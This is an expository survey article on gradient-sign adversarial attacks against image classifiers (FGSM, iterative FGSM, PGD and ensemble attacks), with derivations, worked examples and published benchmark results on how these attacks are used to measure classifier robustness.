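# Iterative gradient-sign attacks and ensemble attacks on image classifiers

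## What the attacks do and what they are used to measure

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. The alteration can be too faint for a person to notice. Gradient-sign attacks are among the simplest ways to make such images. They change every pixel by a small amount, in whichever direction increases the classifier's error. They can take one step (the fast gradient sign method, FGSM) or many, and can use one neural network or several together. Researchers use these attacks mostly to test how easily an adversary could fool a classifier, which they measure by the share of images on which the attack succeeds.

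Christian Szegedy and colleagues drew attention to the problem in 2013, when they used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser, to search for the smallest change that would move an image into a chosen wrong class. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the altered images looked the same as the originals to the human eye, and the same image often fooled networks with other architectures or other training data. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) addressed both findings and replaced the slow search with a single gradient-sign step. The search was also fragile. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) points out that because L-BFGS looks for the smallest possible change, rounding the pixels to 8 bits can sometimes undo it.

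### From pixels to a loss

An image classifier is a function. Its input x is a list of pixel values. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 of them, each a whole number from 0 to 255. Its output is a list of K scores, one per class, which the field calls logits and writes z₁ to z_K. The classifier's answer is the class with the largest logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

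pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label y:

J(x, y) = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose there are three classes with logits 2, 1 and 0, and the first class is correct. Softmax gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the loss is 0.41. Swapping the first two logits makes the network misclassify the image and raises the loss to 1.41.

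Training and attacking use the same loss but different gradients. Training takes the gradient with respect to the network's weights and moves the weights so that the loss falls. An attack leaves the weights alone, takes the gradient with respect to the pixels, and moves the pixels so that the loss rises. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients in a network, supplies either one. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write out the pixel gradient in terms of the logits:

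∇ₓJ = −(1 − p_y) ∇ₓz_y + Σ pᵢ ∇ₓzᵢ, with the sum over every class i other than y

A step along this gradient pushes the correct class's logit down and the other logits up, with each of the others weighted by its current probability. An incorrect class with a relatively high probability therefore influences the step much more than one with a probability near zero.

The attacker wants a wrong answer, and the loss is only a proxy for that. A wrong answer requires p_y to be at most one half, so the loss must be at least log 2, or 0.69. A loss above log K guarantees an error, because p_y is then below 1/K and some other class must have a higher probability. With 1,000 classes, that threshold is 6.9. Between the two values, a tester has to check the predicted label.

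### The constrained problem and its budget

Without a limit on the change, the attacker could simply swap in a picture of something else. The attack is therefore a constrained problem. Given a clean image x with correct label y, find the image x* that solves:

maximise J(x*, y)
subject to ‖x* − x‖∞ ≤ ε, with every pixel value of x* between 0 and 255

The L∞ norm ‖x* − x‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value, and ε is the limit on that change. The norm doesn't limit how many values change, so an attack may as well change every one by the full ε where the pixel range allows. With ε = 16, a value of 100 may end anywhere from 84 to 116, and a value of 250 anywhere from 234 to 255, the top of the pixel range. Nobody can compute the exact maximum of the loss within these limits for a deep network of useful size, so every attack in this family approximates it.

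Some work instead looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's prediction, as Szegedy's group did. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still defines adversarial robustness this way. Finding the smallest perturbation gives a distance for each image, whereas the budgeted form shows whether the attack succeeds at a fixed ε.

Papers state the budget ε on a pixel scale of either 0 to 255 or 0 to 1, and confusing the two can easily ruin a test. Many use the 0 to 1 scale because their networks take pixel values already divided by 255.

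| ε on the 0–255 scale | ε on the 0–1 scale | Where it is common |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.004 | one level of an 8-bit image |
| 4 | 0.016 | white-box tests on ImageNet |
| 8 | 0.031 | tests on CIFAR-10 (small colour images) |
| 16 | 0.063 | transfer attacks on ImageNet-style photographs |
| 76.5 | 0.3 | tests on MNIST (handwritten digits) |

An ε of 8 written without a scale means eight levels out of 255. If 8 is passed to code that expects the 0–1 scale, every possible image falls within the budget and the attack will look very successful. Passing 8/255 to code that expects 0–255 allows less than one level of change. Rounding ε also matters slightly. Croce and Hein list CIFAR-10 models tested at 8/255 separately from those tested at 0.031, which is 7.9 levels, so pixel values saved as whole numbers can change by at most seven levels.

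Preprocessing can add another scale for ε. Goodfellow and colleagues illustrated FGSM on GoogLeNet with ε = 0.007, which they describe as the size of the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after the network converts it to real numbers. That bit is one level, but on the 0–1 scale 0.007 would be 1.8 levels. Their description fits if GoogLeNet's inputs ran from about −1 to 1, where one level is 2/255, or 0.0078.

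The problem above is untargeted, meaning that any wrong label counts as success. A targeted attack picks a wrong label in advance, the target class, and minimises J(x*, y_target) under the same constraints, so the attacker steps against the gradient instead of along it. For a hard test, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, often chose the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability. Targeted attacks are harder in general. In Google Brain's contest at the NIPS 2017 machine-learning conference, with budgets between 4 and 16, the best untargeted entry fooled the submitted defences 78% of the time, while the best targeted entry made them output the target class 40% of the time.

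An L∞ budget has little to do with real attackers, and the people who use it mostly admit this. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call such threat models highly limited, but defend them on the grounds that a classifier that fails under a small, well-defined change will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones. Passing such a test does not show that a classifier will withstand realistic attacks.

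### Counting successes

An attack's success rate covers only the images that the classifier gets right before the attack. It is the fraction of those images that the classifier gets wrong afterwards or, for a targeted attack, assigns to the target class.

Some measures also count images that the classifier gets wrong without an attack. Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the classifier still gets right under attack, and the error rate is the remainder. Croce and Hein tested one defended ImageNet classifier on 1,000 images at ε = 4. It got 634 right when they were clean and 276 right under attack. The error rate under attack was 72.4%, but 366 of those 724 errors also occurred on the clean images. The attack caused the other 358, a success rate of 56.5% on the 634 images that the classifier had got right.

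Papers differ on which images count as successful attacks, and some count any image whose label changes, whether or not the first label was correct. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports "attack success rates" that include every misclassified image. In its benchmark, FGSM, its iterated form and the momentum version score 40.0%, 39.7% and 40.6% against a network trained to resist attacks. Against an ordinary network, VGG-16, the same three attacks range from 36.5% to 57.9%. The resistant network's rates barely differ between attacks, probably because they consist largely of images it gets wrong even without an attack. When an image is crafted on one network and tested on another, the success rate also depends on which network was required to classify the original image correctly.

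### White-box and black-box tests

The target model is the network under test, while the target class is a label. A source model is a network whose gradients the attacker uses to craft the image. Many papers call the target model the victim and the source model the surrogate. In a white-box test, the attacker can compute the target model's gradients, so the target can serve as its own source. In a black-box test, the attacker cannot compute those gradients, but can either query the target and use its outputs or craft the image on source models and rely on transfer, the tendency of such images to fool networks that were not used to craft them.

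Definitions of "white-box" and "gray-box" vary. The US standards agency NIST (2025) uses "white-box" only for an attacker with full knowledge of the system, including its training data, and "gray-box" for one with partial knowledge. Papers were already using these terms for slightly different assumptions by 2018, when *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* advised stating the assumptions explicitly. For a gradient-sign attack, the assumption about access to gradients determines which methods the attacker can use.

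A white-box test is used to estimate how badly a classifier can perform within the budget. Random testing is poor at this because it can easily miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, where a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching the failure. An attack searches for such failures directly, and each success produces an image within the budget that breaks the classifier. If an attack finds no such image, it may just have been too weak, so measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true figure.

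A black-box transfer test measures how vulnerable a model is to an attacker without access to its internals. NIST regards black-box attacks as the most practical kind, since they need only the interface that ordinary users have. An operator who keeps a model's weights private may care most about this test result, which depends heavily on which source models the attacker had.

Carlini and colleagues note that robustness to white-box attackers implies robustness to black-box ones, but the reverse does not hold. This applies to true robustness, whereas a measured white-box score can overstate robustness when the model's gradients are misleading. In Croce and Hein's tests of one CIFAR-10 defence, the strongest of three gradient-based attacks reduced accuracy to 32.3%, while Square Attack, which uses only the model's output scores, reduced it to 20.4%.

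The 2017 contest shows how little an average over black-box attacks can reveal about a defence. Attackers could not query the defences, and the organisers scored all entries on 5,000 secret images. The winning defence classified 95.3% of the attacked images correctly, averaged over all attacks, but only 11.8% under the attack that was most effective against it. The defence with the best worst-case score, 53.6%, ranked 24th. These worst-case scores still overstate robustness, because each is based on the single attack that did the most damage over the whole set. An adversary who could choose a different attack for each image would do at least as well, and usually better.

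### Four uses of the word "ensemble"

The literature on these attacks uses "ensemble" for four different things, sometimes within a single paper.

An ensemble attack crafts one image from the outputs or gradients of K source networks. Kurakin and colleagues, in their account of the contest, explain that an image that fools every network in the set is more likely to fool one outside it. The team that won both attack tracks used a weighted average of eight networks' logits for its untargeted entry. The gradient-sign method then treats the combination as one large classifier.

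An ensemble of attacks runs several attacks in turn against one classifier and combines only their results. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack, the standard example, runs four attacks and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. On the CIFAR-10 defence just mentioned, the four together reduced accuracy to 18.5%, lower than any one did alone. Across 49 defended models in 2020, AutoAttack gave lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for defences, adopted AutoAttack and covered more than 120 models by 2022. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, published that year, automates the choice of attacks.

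The target of an attack can also be an ensemble, a classifier that combines the predictions of several models to get a better answer. Goodfellow and colleagues found in 2014 that averaging models gave no significant protection. The computation can be identical to that of an attack on several source models, since the attacker differentiates a combined output in both cases. But fooling the combined classifier is a white-box result about that classifier, while fooling a network outside the set is a transfer result.

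Ensemble adversarial training is a defence that trains a network partly on adversarial images crafted on other networks. Models trained this way often have "ens" in their names, as in Inc-v3ens3, where it refers to the training method rather than to an ensemble attack. The winning contest entry attacked an ensemble of eight source models, three of which had been trained this way.

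## Taking one gradient-sign step

FGSM replaces the loss with a linear approximation and then finds the best perturbation for that approximation. It finds this perturbation exactly, so any error comes from the linear approximation.

### Deriving the step

Write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, ∇ₓJ(x, y), and δ for the perturbation. When δ is small, the loss stays close to its first-order Taylor expansion:

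J(x + δ, y) ≈ J(x, y) + Σ gᵢδᵢ

The first term doesn't depend on δ. The attacker therefore only has to make the sum as large as possible while keeping every δᵢ between −ε and ε. The limit on one pixel value has no bearing on the others, so each term can be treated separately. The most that gᵢδᵢ can contribute is ε|gᵢ|, and it does so when δᵢ has the full size ε and the same sign as gᵢ. Putting the terms back together gives:

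δ = ε · sign(g), with a predicted gain of ε Σ|gᵢ| = ε‖g‖₁

The sign function returns +1, −1 or 0 for each entry, and the L1 norm ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the entries' absolute values. The attacked image is x* = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y)). Values below 0 are then set to 0, and values above 255 are set to 255. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) point out in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* that the attack requires one backpropagation.

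The size of a gradient-sign step doesn't depend on the overall size of the gradient. If a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.999, the loss gradient is tiny because its formula weights every logit's gradient by 0.001 or less, but the step still moves each pixel value by ε.

An L2 budget limits the perturbation's Euclidean length to some r. All the pixel values share this budget, so the attacker does best to change each one in proportion to its gradient, rather than changing them all by the same amount. The best perturbation is r · g/‖g‖₂, and the predicted gain is r‖g‖₂. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) covers both the L∞ and L2 cases with one lemma: to first order, the gain is the budget times the dual norm of the gradient. The dual of L∞ is L1, and L2 is its own dual.

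Take an image with only three pixel values, a gradient of (0.030, −0.010, 0.002) per level and ε = 4:

| Step | Change to the three values | Predicted gain in loss | Within ε = 4? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sign of the gradient | +4, −4, +4 | 0.168 | yes |
| Normalised gradient of the same Euclidean length | +6.56, −2.19, +0.44 | 0.220 | no |
| The same, clipped to ε | +4, −2.19, +0.44 | 0.143 | yes |

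For its length, a step along the normalised gradient increases the loss more than the sign step does. But it exceeds the L∞ limit on the first value, and once clipped it increases the loss less than the sign step, because it leaves most of the allowed change in the other two values unused.

For a targeted attack, the step becomes:

x* = x − ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y_target))

### Why tiny changes add up

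Goodfellow and colleagues derived the sign step from an argument about linear models. Suppose a model computes a score w·x from n inputs, and the weights have an average absolute value of m. Adding ε · sign(w) to the input raises the score by ε Σ|wᵢ|, which equals εmn. This increase can grow with n even though the L∞ norm of the perturbation stays at ε.

With four weights of 0.5, −0.2, 0.1 and −0.4, their mean size m is 0.3, and a change of one level per input moves the score by 1.2. With the same m and the 268,203 values of a 299 by 299 colour image, one level per value moves the score by about 80,461. Random changes move it much less because they mostly cancel. If every weight had size 0.3, randomly adding or subtracting one level from each value would typically shift the score by 0.3 × √268,203, or about 155. The sign pattern shifts it about 518 times as far, compared with only twice as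 far for four inputs.

The arithmetic is correct, but m normally shrinks as n grows. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues note that networks usually start training with weights whose typical size shrinks as 1/√n, which keeps the neurons' outputs in a stable range. The effect of the perturbation then grows as √n. Going from a 784-pixel MNIST digit to the colour image above multiplies the effect by about 18, compared with 342 in Goodfellow's version. Simon-Gabriel's group proved the √n rule for most common feedforward architectures at the start of training. In their experiments, the rule persisted after training, though strong regularisation weakened it.

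Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, had already objected to the argument on other grounds. If the weights and pixels keep the same distribution as n grows, the score w·x also grows in proportion to n, so the perturbation's relative effect doesn't change. They trained a linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s, once on ordinary 28 by 28 MNIST images and once on copies enlarged to 200 by 200. Both classifiers misclassified 2.7% of clean digits. The typical size per pixel of the perturbation needed to cause errors on 99% of digits was only about 6% smaller in the enlarged images.

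These two objections rest on different assumptions about the weights. Tanay and Griffin's trained weights looked like an average 3 minus an average 7, so they lined up with the digits and the score grew with image size. Random starting weights don't line up with the digits, so the score stays in the same range while the adversarial change grows. A trained deep network probably lies between these two cases.

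Tanay and Griffin also built a linear problem with no adversarial examples. The left half of every image was random noise, and the right half was all black in one class and all white in the other. The classifier learned to ignore the left half and weigh the right half evenly. To cross its boundary, an attacker has to turn the right half grey, which a person would also see as halfway between the classes. Linearity in many dimensions therefore isn't sufficient for adversarial examples, because the classifier must also give weight to something that people don't notice.

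### What one step achieved

FGSM is exact for two-class logistic regression. The loss always rises as the score for the correct class falls, and that score is linear in the pixels, so the sign step is the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss the most. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to separate MNIST 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean digits and 99% after a step of ε = 0.25, with pixel values on a 0–1 scale.

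That is a large budget, about 64 levels out of 255. They defended it on the grounds that MNIST pixels are close to binary, ink or no ink, and that people can still read the altered digits easily. At the same ε, a maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4% of the attacked digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in those wrong answers. A maxout network trained on digits with ±ε of random noise still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM images.

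On CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network reached an error rate of 87.15% at ε = 0.1. This ε applies to preprocessed images with a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, not to images on the 0–1 scale, so anyone repeating the test needs the same preprocessing.

These networks were small, and the results date from 2014. Two years later, FGSM was less effective on ImageNet classifiers. In their work on adversarial training at scale, Kurakin and colleagues attacked an ordinary Inception v3 network, a widely used ImageNet classifier, and found error rates of about 63% to 69% for ε from 2 to 32. Increasing ε sixteenfold therefore changed the error rate by only about six percentage points. The network already misclassified about 22% of clean images, so only part of the error came from the attack.

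If the linear approximation held from ε = 2 to ε = 32, the loss would rise in proportion to ε, and far more images should be misclassified at 32 than at 2. In the physical-world experiments, Kurakin and colleagues found that accuracy stayed roughly level up to ε = 32 and then slowly dropped to almost zero at 128. At 128 the noise made the pictures unrecognisable even to people, so we can learn little about the classifier from those last failures.

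When a single step fails to fool the network, another perturbation within the same budget may still succeed. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, FGSM at ε = 16 fooled the ResNet-50 used to craft the attack on 49.2% of images. I-FGSM, which takes several smaller sign steps within the same budget, fooled it on 99.6%. Nearly every image therefore had an adversarial version within the budget, but the single step failed to find one for about half of them.

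### Stepping towards the least likely class

Many of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are similar, so an untargeted attack may only make the classifier mistake one breed of sled dog for another. Kurakin and colleagues therefore targeted the class with the lowest predicted probability to cause more serious mistakes.

The one-step least-likely-class attack ("step l.l." in their tables) uses the class with the lowest predicted probability on the clean image as the target in the targeted formula. Because that probability is close to zero, the step raises the target's logit at nearly full weight. It also lowers the other logits in proportion to their probabilities, so for a confident network it mainly lowers the predicted class's logit.

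Kurakin and colleagues ran this attack on Inception v3 and counted how often the network still gave the correct label. The network gave the other images wrong labels, which were not necessarily the target label.

| | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 78.4% | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |

Doubling the step size from 8 to 16 made the attack slightly weaker. A perturbation of size 8 also fits within a budget of 16, so a tester who can compute only one gradient can try several step sizes along the same sign pattern and keep whichever fools the network. Each extra step size requires only one more forward pass.

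This attack never uses the correct label, so it is safer than FGSM for adversarial training. A network trained on FGSM images can learn to infer the correct label from the perturbation, an effect called label leaking. A copy of Inception v3 trained on images from this attack kept 73.9% accuracy at ε = 16 against the same single step, but it did not resist repeated steps.

### Is the network linear along the step?

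Many image classifiers are piecewise linear, meaning that the space of possible images divides into regions and the network is exactly linear within each one. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) developed ExactLine, an algorithm that finds every point where a straight line between two images crosses from one region to the next. They used it to test Goodfellow's explanation on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. They argued that the explanation, in its strict form, requires a clean image and its FGSM version to lie in the same region.

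The lines examined in the FGSM direction crossed many regions, usually more than lines of the same length in random directions. In one set of results for an ordinarily trained network, the median ratio of FGSM crossings to random crossings was 1.36, with the middle half of the cases between 0.99 and 1.76. In about a quarter of cases, then, the FGSM line crossed no more regions than a random one.

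The effect of crossing regions depends on how much the gradient changes between them, so Sotoudeh and Thakur compared the gradient at the clean image, which FGSM uses, with the gradient in each region along the line. The average error was above 250%. In networks trained to resist attacks, the line crossed up to five times fewer regions than in ordinary networks, which counts against the claim that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear.

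Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, however, report that first-order predictions closely matched the damage they measured, and that average gradient size tracked vulnerability across networks. Both findings can be true, because the step works as long as the larger gradient entries keep their signs for most of the way, even if their sizes change greatly. The linear argument gives a good reason to start in the sign direction, but it is a poor guide to step size, as the flat ImageNet results also suggest.

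### Does taking the sign waste information?

Because of the sign function, the step changes a pixel value with a gradient of 0.8 by the same amount as one with a gradient of 0.00000001. Several papers since 2021 have argued that this discards useful information and have proposed other ways to scale the gradient.

For a single step, there is little basis for objecting to the sign, since no other step within an L∞ budget increases the linear approximation of the loss more. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking PGD Attack*, cite earlier experiments by Agarwal and colleagues in which the sign clearly beat the raw gradient in FGSM. The dispute is about attacks that take many small steps, where a pixel value need not move by the same amount each time.

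Cheng, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods*, put the case geometrically. For a gradient of (0.5, 0.1), the sign step points 33.7° away from the direction of steepest increase. In general, the angle θ satisfies:

cos θ = ‖g‖₁ / (√n · ‖g‖₂)

The angle between the gradient and its sign vector is zero only if all the gradient entries have the same absolute value. If the entries followed a normal distribution, the angle would be about 37°. A simple remedy is to multiply the gradient by √n/‖g‖₂, which gives it the same Euclidean length as the sign vector, and then clip any entries that exceed the perturbation budget.

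Suppose that, in the three-value example, the budget is 40 and each attack takes ten steps of size 4 on a gradient that never changes. At first the rescaled attack gains 0.220 per step and the sign attack 0.168. In the seventh step of the rescaled attack, the first value reaches its limit, and after that only the two values with smaller gradients add to the gain. After ten steps the rescaled attack has gained 1.43 and the sign attack 1.68. Any advantage from rescaling must therefore come from the gradient changing between steps, or from how the finished image affects other networks.

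Most of the reported gains are on other networks. At ε = 16 with ten steps, Cheng and colleagues raised the average success of I-FGSM on unseen, ordinarily trained networks by 9.8 percentage points with simple rescaling. A second version, which also tunes the scale to limit clipping, raised it by 18.7 points. The same changes helped MI-FGSM much less, which steps along the sign of a running sum of past gradients. Simple rescaling brought no noticeable gain, and the tuned version added 3.3 points. Cheng and colleagues chose the tuned version's setting by its success on networks that reappear in the final comparison, so its reported gains are probably too high.

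The differences are smaller in white-box tests. Yang and colleagues compared three seven-step attacks on 19 combinations of defended network and budget, tuning each attack's step size separately. The sign-based attack was PGD, started from a random point within the budget. Replacing the sign with the raw gradient made the attack weaker in 15 of the 19 cases, by up to about five points of robust accuracy.

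They traced part of the problem to clipping. On one CIFAR-10 network, PGD had pushed 86.9% of pixel values to the edge of the budget after seven steps, compared with 59.1% for the raw gradient. Clipping after every step also erases how far the larger gradients had pushed a value. Their method, RGD, keeps an unclipped perturbation and clips only the copy that it feeds to the network. RGD beat PGD in 17 cases, by at most 1.2 points, and tied in two.

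In the same experiments, the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy after the first of the seven steps was 65.5% under PGD and 58.7% under the raw gradient. The step sizes were tuned for seven steps and only PGD had a random start, so these figures do not show that the raw gradient is stronger in a single-step attack.

Other methods keep part of the gradient's magnitude. *Adaptive Perturbation for Adversarial Attack* (2021) uses the exact gradient direction with a scaling factor chosen for each image, and reports better transfer on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *Sampling-based Fast Gradient Rescaling Method for Highly Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2023) takes the logarithm of each entry's size, standardises the results and squeezes them into a narrow range. Its example turns a gradient of (0.8, 10⁻⁸) into (1.46, 0.54), where the sign would give (1, 1). This example makes the method look slightly better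 than it is, because standardising two unequal numbers always gives +1 and −1, so (0.8, 0.7) would also become (1.46, 0.54).

A sign step of size α equals an ordinary gradient step in which each pixel value has its own step size, α/|gᵢ|. In *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, Tao, Long and colleagues (2025) point out that a rule like this, whose step size depends only on the current gradient, can fail to converge even on simple convex problems. As the gradient entry gᵢ approaches zero, its step size grows without limit, and the pixel value can jump back and forth across the optimum. They instead scale each value by a running average of past steps and prove convergence for convex problems. The proof is only suggestive for deep networks, whose loss isn't convex.

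Wang and colleagues' benchmark compares several of these methods under equal settings, with images crafted on ResNet-50 and success rates averaged over 13 networks, including ResNet-50 itself. A "staircase" version of I-FGSM, which gives larger gradient entries larger steps, scores 31.4%, against 27.7% for the plain sign. The 2023 rescaling method scores 53.9%, against 38.3% for MI-FGSM, but it also averages gradients over several nearby images. VMI-FGSM, which samples nearby images and keeps the sign, scores 52.7%, so most of the gain seems to come from the sampling. The best gradient-based attack in the benchmark, MEF, reaches 77.5% and still uses the sign of the gradient for its steps.

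In *The Power of Decaying Steps*, Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026) tried to improve on MEF by letting each value's step size only shrink over time. With images crafted on ResNet-50, the success rate rose from 94.9% to 96.4% against the VGG-16 network but fell from 65.3% to 58.7% against ViT-B, a vision transformer. The same change raised MI-FGSM's success rate against every unseen network in that comparison, by 0.2 to 7.8 percentage points.

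## Repeating the step within the same budget

FGSM computes one gradient, at the clean image, and relies on it for the whole distance ε. I-FGSM covers the distance in T smaller steps and computes a new gradient before each one. Kurakin and colleagues introduced it in their 2016 paper on the physical world, under the name "basic iterative method". The untargeted version runs as follows:

1. Set x₀ = x, the clean image.
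2. Compute the gradient at the current image: gₜ = ∇ₓJ(xₜ, y).
3. Take a step of size α along its sign: x′ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ).
4. Clip every value of x′ so that it lies within ε of the clean image and between 0 and 255. The result is xₜ₊₁.
5. Go back to line 2 until T steps are done, then output x_T.

A targeted attack subtracts the step in line 3 and uses the target class in place of y.

With T = 1 and α = ε, the output is the FGSM image. Line 2 uses the gradient at the clean image, line 3 gives x + ε · sign(g₀), and the budget clip in line 4 changes nothing because no value has moved by more than ε. The remaining clip, to valid pixel values, is also part of FGSM.

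If α = ε/T, I-FGSM gives the same image as a single step of size ε unless some gradient entry changes sign along the way. If k of a pixel value's T steps go against the first one, the value moves a net ε(1 − 2k/T) from its clean value in the direction of the first step. The whole advantage of I-FGSM at this step size therefore comes from recomputing the gradient.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) became the standard white-box attack largely through *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). The paper's update formula takes the gradient at x, which is clearly a misprint for the current image xₜ. Code that followed the formula literally would lose the advantage of repeating the step, because it would move in the same direction every time and stop at the FGSM image.

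### Clipping as projection

For a pixel value with clean value x, the clip in line 4 is:

Clip(x′) = min{255, x + ε, max{0, x − ε, x′}}

If ε = 16 and a pixel's clean value is 250, clipping lowers a step to 258 to 255 and raises a step to 230 to 234.

In optimisation, projection means replacing a point outside the allowed set with the nearest point inside it, and PGD is named after this step. Finding the nearest point can be hard for a set of arbitrary shape, but here the set is a box, in which each pixel value has its own interval. The squared distance to a point in the box is a sum with one term per pixel value, so each term can be minimised separately. Clipping does this by moving any value outside its interval to the nearer end, so it is an exact projection. Code can apply the budget and the pixel range in either order because the two intervals always overlap.

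The clip has to use the same units as the input. Many networks subtract a mean from each colour channel and divide by a standard deviation, which gives the box a different width in each channel. *GraphRectify* (2026), which trains detectors of adversarial images, uses each dataset's statistics to convert its step size and clipping limits from pixel units to normalised units.

If α = ε/T, the budget clip has no effect, since T steps can't add up to more than ε. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) offers this choice of α as an alternative to clipping. *The Power of Decaying Steps* (Tao and colleagues) defines I-FGSM without a clip and PGD with one. The clip to valid pixels is still necessary in both cases.

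### A worked example with two pixel values

Suppose an image has only two pixel values. Let a and b be the changes to them, each limited to the range from −1 to 1, and let the loss be:

J = 2a + b − 3ab

The gradient is (2 − 3b, 1 − 3a). At the clean image, (0, 0), the loss is 0 and the gradient is (2, 1). Both entries are positive, so FGSM moves to (1, 1), where the linear approximation predicts a loss of 3. The actual loss is 2 + 1 − 3 = 0, the same as at the clean image. Raising either value alone would have increased the loss, but the last term cancels the gain when both rise.

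I-FGSM with α = 0.25 starts in the same direction and then turns:

| Step | Gradient before the step | New (a, b) | Loss J |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (2, 1) | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.56 |
| 2 | (1.25, 0.25) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.75 |
| 3 | (0.5, −0.5) | (0.75, 0.25) | 1.19 |
| 4 | (1.25, −1.25) | (1, 0) | 2 |
| 5 | (2, −2) | (1, −0.25) | 2.5 |
| 6 | (2.75, −2) | (1, −0.5) | 3 |
| 7 | (3.5, −2) | (1, −0.75) | 3.5 |
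| 8 | (4.25, −2) | (1, −1) | 4 |

The gradient for b turns negative once a passes 1/3. From the fifth step on, each step would take a to 1.25, but clipping returns it to 1. The final loss of 4 is the highest in the box. J is linear in each value when the other is fixed, so its maximum must be at a corner, and the other three corners have losses of 2, 0 and −6.

With α = ε/T and T = 4, the attack would have ended at (1, 0), with half the possible loss. b would have risen for two steps and fallen for two, leaving no steps to lower it further. Four steps of 0.5 also require four gradient computations, but they reach the maximum, passing through (0.5, 0.5), (1, 0) and (1, −0.5). A step size of 1 is too large. At (1, 1) the gradient is (−1, −2), so the next step returns to (0, 0), and the attack alternates between these two points, both of which have a loss of 0.

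### White-box success on ImageNet

Dong's group compared the two attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, with ε = 16, T = 10 and α = 1.6. Every network in the study classified these images correctly before the attacks, so the attacks caused all the errors reported below.

| Network attacked | FGSM | I-FGSM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inception v3 | 72.3% | 100.0% |
| Inception v4 | 61.0% | 99.9% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 55.3% | 99.6% |
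| ResNet v2-152 | 72.9% | 98.6% |

With ten times the computation, I-FGSM fooled the network on nearly every image, including the 27% to 45% on which the single step had failed. These are white-box results. On networks that the attack did not use, I-FGSM usually did worse than FGSM. When Dong and colleagues varied ε from 1 to 40 on Inception v3, with α = 1, I-FGSM's success rate soon reached 100%, while FGSM's fell at large budgets. They attribute the fall to FGSM's assumption of linearity, which becomes less accurate farther from the original image.

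An earlier test in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* gave a much weaker result. Kurakin and colleagues attacked their own Inception v3 at the same ε = 16, using 20 steps of size 1. The error rate was 78%, compared with 65% for FGSM, both including images that the network misclassified without an attack. The iterated least-likely-class attack, with the same steps and budget, raised the error rate to about 100%, so adversarial versions did exist for almost all the images.

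Neither paper explains the difference, but a vanishing gradient could produce it. Croce and Hein point out that when a network assigns the correct class a probability very close to 1, rounding can turn the cross-entropy gradient into exact zeros, so a sign step leaves the image unchanged. The loss for an unlikely target class doesn't have this problem. However, Kurakin's group normally trained Inception v3 with label smoothing, which discourages such extreme probabilities, so a vanishing gradient may not be the reason. Either way, a targeted version is worth running before concluding that the remaining images are safe.

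At ε = 16, the same iterated attack also cut accuracy to 1.5% on the network that Kurakin's group had trained to resist single-step attacks.

### Random starts and restarts

Most papers now use "PGD" for I-FGSM with a random starting point. *Torchattacks* (2020), a PyTorch library of attacks, by default adds a number drawn uniformly between −ε and ε to each pixel value before computing the first gradient. The *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) implements the basic iterative method as L∞ PGD without a random start. But Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) start PGD at the clean image in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*. Papers that report PGD results should therefore specify the starting point.

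In the two-value example, a random start can lead the attack to a second, lower peak at the corner (−1, 1), where the loss is 2. The gradient there is (−1, 4), which pushes both values against the edges of the box, so an attack that reaches this corner stays. With α = 0.25, an attack that starts at (−0.5, 0.5) moves through (−0.25, 0.75), (−0.5, 1) and (−0.75, 1) to the corner. If the steps are very small, every start with b > a + 1/3 ends there, and these starts make up about 35% of the box.

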